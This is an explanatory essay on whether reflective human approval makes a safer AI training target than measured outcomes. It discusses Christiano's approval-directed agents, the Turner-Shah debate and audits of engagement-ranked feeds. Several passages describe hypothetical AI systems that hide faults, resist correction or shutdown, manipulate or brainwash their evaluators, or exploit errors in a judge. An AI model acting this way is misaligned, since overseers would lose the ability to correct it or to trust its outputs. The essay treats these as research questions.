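# Is human reflection a safer training target for AI than measured outcomes?

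## The reply that every training target is a proxy

Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to raise its scores. They rarely care about the score itself. A company that trains a recommendation system on clicks wants people to find something worth reading, and a company that trains a coding system on automated tests wants software that works. The intended goal is what the people directing a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a signal they use in place of that goal because they can observe and optimize it. A system can raise the proxy while results on the intended goal stay the same or get worse. One proposed remedy is to train on what people would approve of after careful thought, instead of on measured results. Critics answer that careful approval is only another proxy, and defenders usually reply that every training target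 is one.

The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), headed "You get what you measure", sets out the worry behind the remedy. Christiano, an alignment researcher then working at OpenAI, gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many pitches and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and use it to find a pitch that will persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice can't rely on the same trial and error, because no result the next day shows whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. The helper has to understand what makes the advice good.

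Christiano gives five pairs of this sort, each with one goal that is easy to measure and one that is hard: persuading a person versus helping them find out what is true; raising their reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life; making them feel less uncertain versus increasing their knowledge; reducing reported crime versus reducing crime; and increasing their wealth on paper versus increasing their control over resources. Institutions already favour the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning widens the gap because, as Christiano explained in the post's comments, it largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. In the story, companies that measure value by profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces judged on complaints end up suppressing them.

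Christiano offers no data for this sketch of how things might go. Tobias Baumann objected in the same thread that human organisations also pursue what they can measure, and that the bias towards measurable goals may be a limitation of current methods rather than of advanced AI. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

Several of the easy measures in the story are things people report about themselves, such as life satisfaction, a feeling of uncertainty and a sense of security. Persuasion, another of these measures, shows up in what people agree with. So the story gives little reason to hope that replacing a metric with a human opinion will be enough. Christiano made the same point about systems trained to take actions "predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable". He thought developers could probably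 get such systems to avoid killing people, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. In reply, Carl Shulman quoted Christiano's own earlier remark that a "world which looks appealing on screen" is not the same as a good world.

### One purchase, scored three ways

Suppose an online retailer runs a chat assistant and sincerely wants each customer to end up with a washing machine that suits their household and budget. No dashboard shows whether this goal is met, but the retailer can look for a training signal in at least three places.

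A company could train a sales assistant on how much it sells. Sales are an outcome metric, a proxy measured from results in the world, like clicks or tests passed. The assistant learns to make sales, and telling a hesitant customer that only one machine is left in stock may well raise its score.

It could ask for a rating from one to five when the chat ends. This would be on-the-spot approval, a rating a person gives at once, without further time, information or help. Most people who have used a chatbot have used one trained on this kind of signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the gains this method brought to chatbots as "entirely governed by a proxy objective", on the assumption that scores from human raters in a controlled setting reflect what users want. An assistant trained on such ratings might learn to be pleasant and to praise whichever machine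 the customer already had in mind.

The retailer could instead aim for the customer's considered view. Reflective approval is the rating a person would give after thinking at length, with relevant information and help. For a washing machine, the customer might spend an afternoon going over repair statistics and running costs with a friend who mends appliances. The wording follows *Approval directed agents*, in which Christiano proposes an agent that picks whichever action a person would rate highest "if he considered it at length". The definition doesn't specify whether the customer has used the machine by then, and a judgement made before the purchase can differ a good deal from one made after a year of use.

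Unlike sales figures and end-of-chat ratings, reflective approval mostly doesn't exist, because it depends on what customers would conclude and hardly any of them spend the afternoon reflecting. The retailer has to pay some customers to do so and extrapolate from them, or train a model to predict what customers would conclude. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that formally defining the target would first require formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". In practice, then, anyone who trains on reflective approval is training on an estimate of it.

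### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the fact that training can adjust a system only through a number, a ranking or a label that a person or a machine produces. The customer's real interest in a quiet, durable washing machine cannot change the assistant's parameters until somebody turns it into such a signal. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, an older statement of the company's plans, accordingly emphasized engineering a "scalable training signal" aligned with human intent.

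The next claim is that no such signal is identical to the intended goal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, look at proxies in government, brains, markets and animal mating, and give reasons why anyone with a complex goal will almost inevitably use one. The goal may not be observable, just as the retailer cannot see how well a machine suits a kitchen it has never visited. A perfect proxy would often have to anticipate every relevant consequence, including whether the family grows and whether the manufacturer stops making spare parts. Consistent choice also requires a ranking, which puts price, noise and durability on a single scale. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) presents the problem as a dilemma for decision theory. Nobody can write down and use a utility function broad enough to capture what people value,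 and a function narrow enough to write down leaves out things that matter.

If both steps hold, sales, the end-of-chat rating and the considered view are all proxies, so objecting that one of them is "only a proxy" doesn't help the retailer choose. The retailer has to ask which signal leads to better purchases and which does less damage when the assistant learns to game it.

The argument is mostly right, but its second step does not hold in every case. Someone who wants a program that wins at chess can train it on wins. John and colleagues allow that very simple systems may have a perfect proxy, and they mention biological signals that an animal cannot fake because they depend causally on the quality they indicate. In a comment on Christiano's post, Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might themselves be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world,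 in which case proxies could eventually represent them, though he said he didn't know. For now, the step seems to hold for good advice, honest reporting and useful software, which are the goals people disagree about.

A system trained on a signal may also learn to pursue something other than that signal. The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that score well in training because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano sees no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. Such systems could arise under any of the retailer's three options. A comparison of proxies can set them aside only if every signal is equally likely to produce them, and the argument gives no reason to assume that.

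Reflective approval also has to be measured, and measuring it takes more steps than measuring sales. In a conference talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described training on human feedback as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the desired result and the achieved one. For the retailer, the chain runs from what the customer needs, to what the customer would say after an afternoon's thought, to what a few paid customers did say, to what a model trained on those few predicts for everyone else. Sales can be read directly from the retailer's accounts. Reflective approval may still be the better target, because a purchase is plainly a bad measure of need, and several good approximations may be more accurate than one bad one.

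The argument also gives no positive reason to prefer human judgement. It removes one objection to training on reflective approval, but it removes the same objection to training on clicks.

### Buying time and solving the problem

If the comparison favours the considered view, how much the retailer gains depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for high scores on the proxy or is trained towards them. Schulman defines a proxy objective as a "locally-valid approximation", and a strong optimizer moves outside the range where the approximation holds. A weak assistant trained on considered judgements has few ways to raise its score other than giving good advice. A much stronger one could look for a wrong argument that still convinces the customer after an afternoon of reflection and a talk with a friend.

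Neth argues that under plausible assumptions about value, maximizing any fixed proxy eventually makes things worse by the standard of the true goal, though it may help at first. If so, a better proxy delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. Christiano describes a similar pattern, in which people at first notice what is going wrong, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions. Eventually these repairs become too complex for human reasoning, so people leave them to trial and error, and the repairs too end up serving some easily measured objective.

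The claim that every proxy breaks under enough pressure is still weaker than it sounds. Neth's result concerns the long run in a model, and he points out that we can't infer from it how fast the damage arrives without further assumptions about the optimization process. John and colleagues hold that a proxy comes under pressure to fail whenever feedback rewards it and the system is complex enough that the proxy can be raised without advancing the goal. Whether the proxy then fails depends on what constrains it, and some proxies stay informative even while everyone's scores inflate.

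The value of the extra time also depends on whether anyone uses it. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) lists ways in which reliance on bad proxies could become permanent. Whoever gives up the profitable metric first may lose out to competitors. Those who profit may capture the regulator. People may also reasonably doubt that anything is wrong, since they could be better off in absolute terms for a while. A better proxy might reduce that doubt if its failures are easier to see, and people would then argue less about whether to act. But it might also keep everything looking fine for longer, so that people depend on the system far more heavily by the time it fails.

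Much of the disagreement over whether reflective approval is progress comes from two uses of the word "progress". It can mean less expected harm at a given level of capability, so that fewer customers using this year's assistant end up with the wrong machine. It can also mean solving the problem, which here would require a signal that developers could safely optimize as hard as they liked. In an interview excerpted in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Christiano describes the first step of one alignment strategy as developing an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with", and adds that ideally it would capture this exactly. His remark includes both meanings. A defender who says reflective approval reduces expected harm therefore doesn't contradict a critic who says it leaves the problem unsolved.

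Neth defines two measures of the loss from maximizing a proxy. Write *u* for true value, *s\** for the state that results from maximizing the proxy, and *s₀* for the state before optimization. The ideal proxy loss is the highest attainable *u* minus *u(s\*)*, and the actual proxy loss is *u(s₀)* minus *u(s\*)*. In his toy example, true value is the sum of two goods, *x* and *y*, limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only *x*. Maximizing the proxy drives *y* to zero and gives a true value of about 4.25, while the best attainable is about 6.64, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 regardless of the starting point. The actual loss does depend on the starting point. Someone who starts with three units of each good, a true value of 6, ends up worse off by about 1.75, while someone who starts with two of each, a true value of 4, ends up better off by about 0.25. Maximizing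 the proxy can therefore improve on the starting point and still fall well short of the best attainable value.

Under the same definitions, subtracting one proxy's loss from the other's cancels both the ideal and the starting point, leaving only the difference in true value between the states the two proxies lead to. The retailer therefore doesn't have to know what perfect advice would look like to rank sales against considered judgement. It does need a way of judging the resulting purchases that is better than either signal, and that is often the hard part. Neth's losses also assume that the system maximizes the proxy. Real systems stop short of that, and the ranking could depend on how far they get. Considered judgement could be well ahead of sales for a weak assistant but level with it, or behind, for a strong one.

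Comparing two training signals therefore means asking how closely each one tracks the intended goal, how much optimization pressure it can withstand before it stops tracking that goal, and what its failure looks like.

A proxy can do well on one question and badly on the next. John and colleagues open their article with an example. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The number of corpses rose exponentially, but the rats underground seemed unaffected. As the corpses piled up, the officials began paying for tails instead and opened the scheme to the whole population at one cent a tail. A tail is a reasonable sign of a dead rat as long as nobody has a reason to separate the two. The bounty gave people a reason, and rats without tails were soon running about the city, free to breed. Some residents also farmed rats for the money. The failure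 was at least easy to notice, but it was hard to undo. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the population surged.

The third question may be the difficult one for considered judgement. An assistant that pushes bad machines to raise sales causes returns and complaints within weeks. An assistant that has learned to satisfy a careful customer may fail less often, but its faults will tend to be where the customer did not think to look.

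## Christiano's approval-directed agent and the claim that it fails gracefully

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano argued that a system guided by a human's considered approval would fail more mildly than one that pursues a goal. He describes a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. At each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after careful thought, takes the action with the highest expected rating, observes what happens and starts again.

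Hugh is the judge, the person or model whose approval serves as the proxy. Arthur relies on Hugh's foresight approval, a judgement of an action made before anyone sees its consequences. Christiano tells Hugh to rate actions higher if he expects them to turn out better, but only Hugh's expectations count. If Arthur is playing chess and finds a winning move that would look like a blunder to Hugh even after long thought, Arthur doesn't play it, though an agent with the goal of winning would.

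Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than those of the less capable of the two. Hugh might still want Arthur, because using it is faster and cheaper than having Hugh think carefully. The retailer's customers would be glad to have an assistant that advised each of them as well as a knowledgeable friend could after an afternoon's work, even if it never did better.

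In a later note on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, Christiano concedes that approval-directed agents have only as much foresight as their users, and adds that this is in some sense why they are robust. The user therefore has to stay "within striking distance" of the system. He thinks it would be fine if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds, and the person could use other AI systems to help. He expected the limit on the agents' foresight to rise, and he meant this arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote.

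### An apathetic Hugh and a badly chosen goal

In Christiano's main example of failure, Hugh feels extremely apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially, so Arthur "would just behave lackadaisically". People would soon notice the poor work and could fix it by getting Hugh to pay attention. By contrast, an agent given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its developers and resist correction, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goal if they changed it.

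Arthur lacks this incentive because Hugh also rates hiding a fault. Arthur doesn't hide one as long as a thoughtful Hugh would disapprove of hiding it. Christiano makes the same argument about shutdown in *Abstract approval-direction*. An agent with strong instructions to turn itself off may believe that it could serve its users better by staying on, but it shuts down if the user rates shutting down highest.

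A failure is graceful if it is small, noticeable and correctable, and the system does not try to hide it. Christiano thinks many mistakes about approval would be graceful. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, it can't use all of its cleverness, and people can fix that by trial and error. If Arthur can't work out what Hugh wants, it will probably do very little or ask him.

On Arbital, Christiano describes the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape with a massive "crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right answer. Even a poor model of people is enough to predict that they don't approve of being killed. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and he expects that to lead eventually to the right behaviour.

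Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed. As Christiano reports the objection, a system that predicts Hugh might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, use a slightly wrong definition of utility, and then kill the users because that scores highest in its calculation. Christiano was not persuaded. To a human this looks like a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve, and he thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain.

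The apathetic Hugh is a convenient example because his carelessness affects every rating about equally and makes no particular disaster attractive. Christiano's essay has a less reassuring example, in which Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the expected rating for driving across is 0.99, so Arthur drives.

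The fault here is in Hugh's rating scale, which treats a slightly slower route and a fatal accident as equally wrong. Arthur has predicted Hugh's ratings well, and nobody has deceived anyone. If Hugh gave a safe detour 0.999 when the bridge was sound and 1 when it wasn't, the detour's expected rating would be about 0.999, and Arthur would take it. But people might discover the bad scale only when a bridge fell. Of the four parts of graceful failure, approval-direction gives the best reason to expect the last, that the system won't hide its faults. It gives much less reason to expect every failure to be small.

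Christiano lists two cases in which an approval-directed agent might still hide mistakes. Hugh might himself approve of actions that conceal a mistake, or the developers might accidentally specify the wrong judge, one with its own purposes. Such a judge would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the error and the judge would lose its influence. Christiano thought a botched attempt to specify Hugh was unlikely to produce another mind as capable as Hugh, and would probably fail harmlessly.

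Christiano was more worried about the version in which Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from labelled examples, and he wouldn't have wanted to use it where the stakes were high. This version is also the closest to current practice.

### How long Hugh should think

Christiano had reservations about letting Hugh think for too long. Someone who reflects for a very long time, or who finds himself inside a thought experiment, might come to care less about the real world or decide that he is living in a simulation. An accurate prediction of what he would then say could be useless as a guide for Arthur.

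Christiano preferred "a few hours" of reflection, perhaps at a desk under normal conditions. People's values and beliefs don't usually drift far in an afternoon, and an afternoon's thought is much easier to predict than a century's.

A few hours may be enough because Hugh is judging actions rather than whole futures. To say how good the next billion years would be, he would need to know more than humanity does and perhaps become a different person. Christiano argues in *Abstract approval-direction* that to judge an action, Hugh needs to know everything Arthur knows and nothing more. Christiano illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and thinking time. If Hugh uses at least as much of each as Arthur does, Arthur can do as well by predicting Hugh's opinion as by predicting the diamond's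 location.

Christiano therefore wants the judge to consider each short step at length. A forum post titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains this with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the next move it would choose after a very long search.

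Hugh must understand what Arthur understands, which is harder than the box example makes it look. A system that has read every repair manual ever printed can know things that no one could check in a few hours. Christiano's answer was again to give Hugh AI assistants. He called it a key question whether people can use such assistants to understand everything their AI systems "understand".

### The exchange of 2019

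Alex Turner discussed the claim of graceful failure in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019), a review of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it from what people do. Turner worried that this approach needs several components to each be accurate enough. For example, the machine must have a good model of human mistakes and correctly identify the human in its representation of the world. If it extrapolates the "preferences" of something that isn't quite the person, the result could be tragic.

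Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, does what a predictor of his overseer Hugh's approval recommends at each step. Turner held that this differs from maximizing a signal over time, which gives a system reasons to gain power and avoid correction, whatever the signal is. Following a predictor doesn't, so he thought errors in the prediction would almost certainly not turn Arthur against human interests.

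One commenter was puzzled by the comparison because an approval-directed agent also has to learn or specify what considering something "at length" means, and needs a model of the present human as the starting point for that reflection. The commenter therefore found it "not obvious" that the design was much more robust, but still leaned towards Christiano's approach overall.

Turner replied that the designs differ in how they fail, though not necessarily in which problems they face, and said he held these views lightly. If Arthur's idea of reflection is a bit off, Turner expected reduced performance rather than disaster. He added that Arthur doesn't have to locate Hugh in the world and only has to reproduce what Hugh would say after reflecting, which developers should be able to train in the normal way.

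The two designs share the difficulty, as the commenter said, but Turner was right that its consequences could differ between them. But his claim about those consequences assumes that nothing pushes Arthur towards the cases where the predictor is most wrong. He gave no argument for that, and three years later he argued the opposite. His remark about normal training also assumes that developers have examples of reflective approval to copy, and few exist.

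Another commenter raised a problem that doesn't depend on prediction errors. The commenter called grounding everything in approval the genius of the design and potentially its drawback, because Arthur keeps a good property such as accuracy only where approval rewards it. If Arthur learns something that Hugh would rather it didn't know, Arthur has a reason to conceal the fact or act as if it were false. The concealment fits Hugh's own preferences, so the person who would need to notice it would rather not. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of the apathetic Hugh, whose mistakes come to light quickly.

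### Turner's argument that the agent will look for errors

In 2022, Turner argued that people should give up on any design that motivates an AI to get high marks from an evaluator. He included approval-directed agents with many possible actions among these designs.

He asks the reader to imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard, so he gains from anything that earns her good opinion, including fooling her. In the other, she makes him care about working hard itself, so he gains nothing from fooling her.

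The objection to the family applies to Arthur with little change. Any judge will misjudge some outputs, and some of those are exploits, which score well on the proxy but badly on the intended goal. A system that optimizes for the highest score has as much reason to choose an exploit as good work, and more when the exploit scores higher. This design sets the evaluator and the agent against each other, which Turner compares to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside it.

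Turner thinks longer deliberation doesn't remove the problem. He imagines judges who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. There are so many possible plans, he argues, that some sequence of commands would impair all of these judges and make them return a huge number. A commenter answered that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, and would refuse to grade any plan he still couldn't safely evaluate. Turner replied that any evaluation that isn't perfectly robust gets hacked. Such a plan plausibly exists, but Turner's conclusion also depends on whether a particular agent could find it, which is much harder to judge.

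Turner's claim about Arthur is more limited. Arthur chooses among actions, and there are far fewer actions than plans. With a small set of actions, Turner expects the problem to be "pretty tame". But if a single action can be something like a three-paragraph description in English, he expects a smart agent to find seriously harmful ones that the judge rates highly. Every reply a chat assistant writes is an action of about that size. He was around 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and around 90% confident if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the agent. These are his own beliefs, unsupported by experiments.

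An earlier version of this worry appeared in the comments on Christiano's essay. One reader imagined running a simulated Hugh for every possible action, each with a dial to show his approval, and predicted that the highest-rated option would be a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving. Someone replied that this happens only if Arthur searches over whole sequences and Hugh rates each one as a whole. The harm would also come from describing the sequence to the simulated Hugh, not from carrying it out.

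That reply depends on how much counts as a single action. Issa Rice, in notes on the possibility of such agents, observes that Christiano sometimes counts even something as large as "help me stay in control" as one. If Arthur's actions are that large, the restriction to single actions gives Hugh little protection.

### The reply that instilled values can go wrong too

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an agent motivated to get high marks might trick the evaluator, but he asked what alternative would do better, and why. Any powerful system selects strongly among possible plans, and if it selects for something slightly different from what people want, the results are bad, whether the mistake is in an evaluator or in the system's own values.

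A boy has to learn to value hard work from somewhere, and his mother might instill something close to it instead. Shah imagines a boy who values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for producing diamonds may have been looking at pictures of diamonds without realizing it. The resulting AI directly values pictures of diamonds, and it isn't trying to fool anyone.

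Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. If two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one about pink ones and one about white ones, became superintelligent, he argued, both would make diamonds, while an agent that cares about evaluations of diamonds would not. Shah agreed that small differences between good values may not matter much, but he denied that the mistakes of training would always be small. He also said that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent in question can't exploit its errors. The evaluator could examine the reasoning that produced a plan, and even the history of the agent's training, as well as the finished plan.

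One commenter argued that a design based on evaluations is always worse than one based on direct values. In this argument, the evaluation design has a total difficulty of *d₁* + *d₂*, where *d₁* is the difficulty of getting the right values into a system and *d₂* is the extra gap between caring about a thing and caring about its evaluation. The direct design has only *d₁*, so it is easier if both numbers are positive. Shah thought *d₂* would be close to zero once people had dealt with *d₁*, because the tools for checking whether a system has learned the right values also make an evaluator hard to fool. Neither of them had a way to measure *d₁* or *d₂*.

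One point in Turner's favor still holds after Shah's comparison. Even if everything goes to plan, the boy who cares about his mother's evaluation wants to fool her, while the boy who cares about work doesn't. The second boy can deceive himself, but only by accident. Turner conceded to Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these discussions, that people do talk themselves into dangerous ideas.

Christiano anticipated a version of Shah's reply in *Abstract approval-direction*. He separated worries about defining the judge's approval from worries about building something that optimizes it, and said that a goal-directed design meets a precisely analogous problem in each case. In his account, the sceptic complains that the problems are equally serious for both designs and that talk of approval only hides them. He accepted that people would have to solve or avoid these problems on either approach, but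 disagreed that a better theory of rational goal pursuit was the way to do so. So he claimed only that approval-direction makes some research unnecessary, which doesn't support the idea that the hard problems go away.

### Which premise carries the disagreement

The people in this dispute mostly agree that Arthur is less dangerous when it considers a handful of ordinary actions. Turner calls the danger tame in that case. Ryan Carey, commenting on Christiano's Arbital note, accepted the crater argument for actions within the range of what people normally do. He doubted it for a system that optimizes, since the highest-scoring action may be an extreme case nobody had in mind.

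The more actions Arthur considers, the more he tends to overrate the one he picks. Suppose the candidates are all equally good and his predictions of Hugh's rating contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. Arthur will overrate the top-rated of ten candidates by about 1.5 points on average, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9. This is harmless if the candidates really are equally good, but if some are terrible and Arthur's errors about those are large, a wide search will sooner or later reach one that he badly overrates.

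Turner's earlier defence, that Arthur follows a prediction and doesn't maximize a signal, is partly true. Arthur doesn't act now to change what Hugh will say later, so it has no reason to flatter Hugh, wear him down or take control of the rating system. This protects Hugh from manipulation over time, but not from a single reply that happens to look much better than it is, because on Christiano's definition Arthur still takes the highest-rated action available at every step, which is a form of maximization. This seems to explain how Turner could defend the design in 2019 and reject it in 2022 without either argument being foolish.

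Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, restates the argument that approval direction protects against manipulation. An agent that wants a good evaluation from its supervisor at the end will manipulate or deceive him to get one. An agent that seeks its supervisor's current approval for each plan will usually drop a plan to brainwash him, because he hasn't been brainwashed yet and dislikes the plan. Byrnes finds something similar in people who take pride in their honesty. Such a person wouldn't trick a friend he admires into thinking him honest, even if he were sure it would work, because he imagines the friend being appalled while he is still considering the plan. Byrnes allows that the person might do it anyway if other motives were stronger.

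Christiano acknowledged in 2014 that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions. His remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur would pursue a line of thought only if Hugh would approve of pursuing it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots. One reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors one level down. The objection seems partly right. The remedy would rule out a deliberate search for errors, but Arthur could still find one by accident through a series of steps that each looked harmless. Developers would also have to supervise the system's internal steps, which is harder than rating its outputs.

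Turner objects to agents that want high evaluations but not to using evaluations in training, and this may be the most important point in his argument for anyone choosing a training signal. He says that rewards shape a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Shah expects most systems in the near to medium term to have goals of their own even if developers train them with elaborate human evaluation, and Turner agreed that this training would produce such agents. If they are right, reflective approval can be a good training signal even though "maximize reflective approval" would be a bad motive.

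Developers may not be able to tell which of the two they have produced. A commenter on Turner's 2019 review noted that, in a related design, end-to-end training makes it hard to distinguish a system that finds and reports a good plan from one that maximizes the chance that people think they are reading a good plan. Both systems score well as long as the judge can't tell them apart.

The remaining premise, that the judge can keep pace with the system, is probably the most important. If the judge understands what the system understands, a wide search turns up few exploits, training instils fewer mistaken values, and it matters less whether the system seeks approval or was only shaped by it. All three problems get worse if the judge falls behind. Turner's 90% and Christiano's "striking distance" are opposite guesses about how well the judge can keep up.

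The sceptics and the optimists also disagree about how much AI assistance would help the judge. Christiano's programme, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, was meant to improve the judge and the agent in small steps, with each generation of assistants helping people to evaluate the next. Byrnes doesn't think it would work, and he sees two problems with approval-directed agents that lack it. First, a person can't inspect the billions or trillions of plans that useful AI systems would consider, so a learned model of the judge has to do it, and the model's evaluations may differ from the real judge's. Second, the agent is limited by what the judge knows, because an AI inventing a new technology will consider ideas that its supervisor has never heard of, and a faithful imitation of the supervisor can't evaluate them.

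Easing either problem worsens the other. If developers let the stand-in learn things the supervisor doesn't know, nobody can check its ratings against his. If they keep it close to what he knows, they have to accept a less capable agent, which competitors may not do. MONA, a training method that tests a version of foresight approval experimentally, runs into this loss of capability. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether a path from the idea to safe advanced AI exists.

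## Social media feeds ranked by engagement and by what users say they want

Social media provides measurements, whereas the dispute about Arthur relies on imagined cases. Platforms rank posts for billions of people by a measured outcome and sometimes also ask those people what they think of the posts.

The outcome is engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on a post, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching to the end. It is an outcome metric, like the retailer's sales. For each post it might show, the platform uses a model trained on past behaviour to predict how likely this user is to take each action. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

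score = w₁ · p(like) + w₂ · p(reply) + w₃ · p(watch) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

The weights a feed gives to different actions strongly affect which posts appear first. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that in the formula Twitter published in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores about 0.08. If the same user has a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 1% chance of replying to it, that post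 scores 0.28 and appears higher. X, as Twitter is now called, replaced its hand-written rules in January 2026 with a model based on the chatbot Grok, but PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* describes a system that still turns predicted actions into scores.

A platform can rank a feed by stated preference with the same kind of model it uses to rank by engagement. It asks some users about some posts, for instance whether they want to see more like this one, and trains the model to predict everyone else's answers. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a reason to expect these answers to differ from engagement. He wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

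### The audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares engagement with what users say they want, using the same people for both. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who completed 1,730 surveys because many took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched a chronological feed of the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which helps separate the algorithm's effect from the person's own choice of whom to follow.

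Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each one, they reported which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves, whether the tweet was political, and whether it attacked people on the left or right. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies was 0.24 SD higher, appearing in about 11.6% of the algorithm's tweets and about 8.5% of the chronological ones. Readers felt worse about the opposing side after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 SD.

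The differences in what users said they wanted were much smaller. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. On a scale from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), political tweets averaged about 0.47 in the algorithm's feed and 0.52 in the chronological one. So people wanted most of what they saw in both feeds. Ranking by engagement went mildly against their stated wishes, and only on politics.

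The results apply to Twitter's feed at one moment, and that feed may not have been ranked by engagement alone. Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 1,387 times in the algorithm's timelines, far more often than any other account's. The newsletter Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

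### The cost of following stated preferences

Milli's team also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person rated highest on the question about wanting to see more, with ties broken at random. They present this analysis, which they had not registered in advance, as exploratory.

The feed ranked by what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's own feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would have seen fewer tweets from the right and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans as in Twitter's feed. How readers felt about either side did not differ significantly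 between the two feeds.

This may be fine if the feed is there for people to enjoy, but it is a drawback if the feed is supposed to help them understand people they disagree with. The researchers reduced the problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other party. This rule adds the researchers' own view of what a good feed contains, which users had not asked for.

The finding may not hold on other platforms. An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others found that ranking by stated preference reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli's team could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

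The audit also put very little optimization pressure on the survey answers, because it used them only to choose ten tweets from twenty. Nobody trained a system to earn good answers, and nobody wrote tweets to get them. The audit therefore can't show whether stated preference is prone to overoptimization, where pushing a proxy further makes the real result worse. It also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them for almost every post.

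Survey answers are more reflective than engagement, as Milli and colleagues say, but only slightly. The survey took about half an hour and covered around twenty tweets, which left roughly a minute and a half for each tweet and all the questions about it. Participants had no extra information and no help. Someone who said "yes" to a false rumour because it sounded true might have said "no" after checking it. The answers record on-the-spot approval, much like the ratings people give chatbots, and involve far less reflection than the afternoon of thought that Christiano had in mind for Hugh.

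Interviewing people about what they want from a feed comes somewhat closer to human reflection. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from such an interview 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. Those who specified their preferences through a structured manual procedure had no clear preference between the resulting feed and the baseline. The extra questioning seems to have helped, but participants still judged the feeds by their immediate reactions.

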